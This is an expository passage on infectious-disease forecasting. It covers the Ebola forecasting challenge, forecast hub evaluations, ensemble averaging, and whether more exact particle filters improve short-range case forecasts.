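In the Ebola Forecasting Challenge of 2015, eight teams received the same data from four simulated outbreaks based on the epidemic in Liberia. At five dates in each outbreak, they forecast weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*, report these average errors, as a percentage of the true number of cases:

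| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 57% |
| Median of the individual teams | 40% |
| Simple average of the teams | 30% |
| Average weighted by earlier accuracy | 27% |
| The model that had generated the outbreaks, refitted to the published data | 24% |

The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine team that had forecast the real Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone entered a similar SEIR model, again fitted by particle MCMC. Its central forecasts were among the worst, and Viboud and colleagues describe its errors, and those of a simple growth curve, as more than twice as large as any other team's. But it was one of the two best-calibrated entries, judged by how often the true value fell inside its 50% intervals. The intervals were very wide, though, spanning about 160 cases for a central forecast of 100, so they would have given a planner little guidance on how many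 beds to prepare.

In *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018) attribute the errors mainly to holding each simulation's transmission rate at its last value. Because incubation took about six days and reporting another week, the latest counts contained almost no information about transmission in the final 13 days. The model filled in those days with a random walk, and the forecast carried its last, poorly known value forward. Transmission was declining in most of the simulated outbreaks, as in the real epidemic, so the forecasts tended to be too high.

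They suggest averaging the rate over the last few weeks and fitting only recent data. A more exact filter would not have corrected either choice. Computing time was not an obstacle either, since a typical fit took 5 to 20 minutes on eight processor cores.

The two most accurate teams fitted only the recent part of each outbreak. One, from the US health department, also used an SEIR model with a random walk, but added a trend to it. The other, from Imperial College London, used a simple renewal model. Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues (2018), in *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence*, fitted that model by MCMC and found that choosing the fitting period by judgement improved the forecasts. They propose the model as a natural baseline for other methods. Its success suggests that forecasters should try refitting a simple model to recent data before building a more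 complicated filter.

### Forecast hubs

A forecast hub collects predictions from many teams for the same places and dates. Most hubs score these predictions with the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from a set of prediction intervals. Many also include a baseline that repeats the latest count, with an interval based on past changes. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes a baseline of this kind in the European COVID-19 hub.

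Models of very different kinds have done well. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), the best individual entries in the US COVID-19 hub included an autoregressive model, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, and a renewal model with Bayesian estimates of R_t. In Italy's influenza hub, *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one epidemic model's errors were 27% lower than the baseline's. One statistical model's errors were 15% or 23% lower, depending on the measure, while a mixed model did better than the baseline on one measure and worse on the other. The study's own neural network, which incorporates the equations of an epidemic model, performed about as well as the existing entries.

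A method's rank can change considerably from one season to the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that generates whole influenza seasons the way image generators produce pictures. In the American FluSight hub, the model ranked 24th of 27 by WIS in 2023–24, and its 90% intervals contained only 72% of later observations. A year later, after changes to its training data and algorithm, it was among the top models. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* adds that rankings can also depend on the place and the size of the outbreak.

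Averaging forecasts from several models has been more dependable than relying on one. In the 2026 review by Moss and colleagues, Australia's combined forecast consistently did better than any of the four models that contributed to it. Two of these were stochastic SEIR models, one followed chains of infection and one was autoregressive. The combined forecast gave every team equal weight, but the researchers checked the models each week and left out any forecast that looked implausible, so some of its advantage may have come from this screening.

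Giving better models more weight in a combined forecast doesn't always help. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* notes from earlier work that weighted averages did well for COVID-19 deaths in the United States, where the models' accuracy was stable, but were less accurate for cases, where it varied from week to week. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the health agency's combined 14-day forecasts were well calibrated and often performed about as well as the best combination chosen in hindsight.

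In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) compared 14 models and six ways of combining them on 324 simulated outbreaks. Epidemic models performed better relative to statistical ones at 14 days ahead than at 7. In the real Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, by contrast, an autoregressive model overtook the SEIR model beyond one week. The simulated outbreaks probably favoured epidemic models, because another epidemic model had generated them. On real COVID-19 data, the individual models did worse, but the median of their forecasts remained accurate. Disagreement between the models also predicted larger errors.

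These hub evaluations rank complete systems, which differ in their data, epidemic models, rules for future transmission and manual adjustments, so none of them isolates the contribution of a particle filter. The renewal model's success in the US hub supports the use of renewal models but doesn't show which method to use to fit them. To compare fitting methods, a hub would need two entries that differed only in the filter.

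### Whether a more exact filter forecasts better

With enough particles, a particle filter comes as close as desired to the exact answer for its model, which an ensemble Kalman filter generally cannot do. This makes its forecasts better only if errors in the filtering calculation make up a substantial part of the forecast error.

Replacing an approximate filter with an exact one often improves the forecast only slightly. In the earlier example with 100 infections a day, the 14-day forecast had a standard deviation of 0.39 on the log scale, including an uncertainty of 0.06 in today's R_t. If an approximate filter added an independent error of 0.02 to R_t, then over 14 days, with a generation time of 3.3 days, that error would contribute about 0.08 and raise the forecast's standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.40. An exact filter would therefore make the forecast only about 2% more precise.

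Parag's tests of EpiFilter gave a similar result. In 200 simulated epidemics for each of several scenarios, its squared error in R_t was typically 2 to 10 times smaller than EpiEstim's. However, it predicted the next day's cases no better than EpiEstim did with a window chosen for prediction. One reason is that the R_t estimates used counts from later days, which were not available for the predictions. Another is that daily counts vary by chance even when R_t is known. If 100 cases are expected, Poisson noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the error in R_t adds an error of 5, the total is about 11, and knowing R_t perfectly would reduce it only to 10.

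In the Ebola challenge, the model that generated the outbreaks still had a forecast error of 24% when another group refitted it to the noisy data. In one outbreak, reporting noise created a false decline, and every model, including the original one, failed to predict the growth that followed. A weighted average of the teams' forecasts had an error within three percentage points of the refitted model's, without any improvement in the individual fits, probably because the teams' errors partly cancelled.

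The comparison by Temfack and Wyse described earlier comes closest to testing the filter alone. Particle and ensemble Kalman versions of the same model had almost the same errors in R_t. The comparison tested estimates of R_t, not forecasts, but with differences this small, the accuracy of short-range forecasts is unlikely to differ much.

Filtering errors matter in some situations. When infections are few, a normal distribution poorly represents the chance that an outbreak dies out, and Lewis and colleagues' Kalman filter underestimated the reproduction number in a slow-growing epidemic. After a sudden change in a large outbreak, the particle filter can be less accurate. In the lockdown example, the bootstrap filter's estimate of 1.37 and the exact value of 0.96 would lead to 14-day forecasts that differ about fivefold. The Kalman filter, although approximate, is much closer to the exact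 answer in this example than a particle filter with 100,000 particles.

A forecaster can check whether the particle filter is limiting accuracy by rerunning past forecasts with 10 times as many particles and scoring both versions on the same days. If the scores improve, the original filter had too few particles. If they don't, the filter may still be inaccurate, because after an abrupt change in the transmission rate even the larger set may contain no particle near the true rate. Rerunning the forecasts with an ensemble Kalman filter, or with a few particles taking much larger steps, would help detect that failure. If those forecasts are also similar, better reporting data or a different rule for future transmission is more likely to improve the forecast than a more exact filter.
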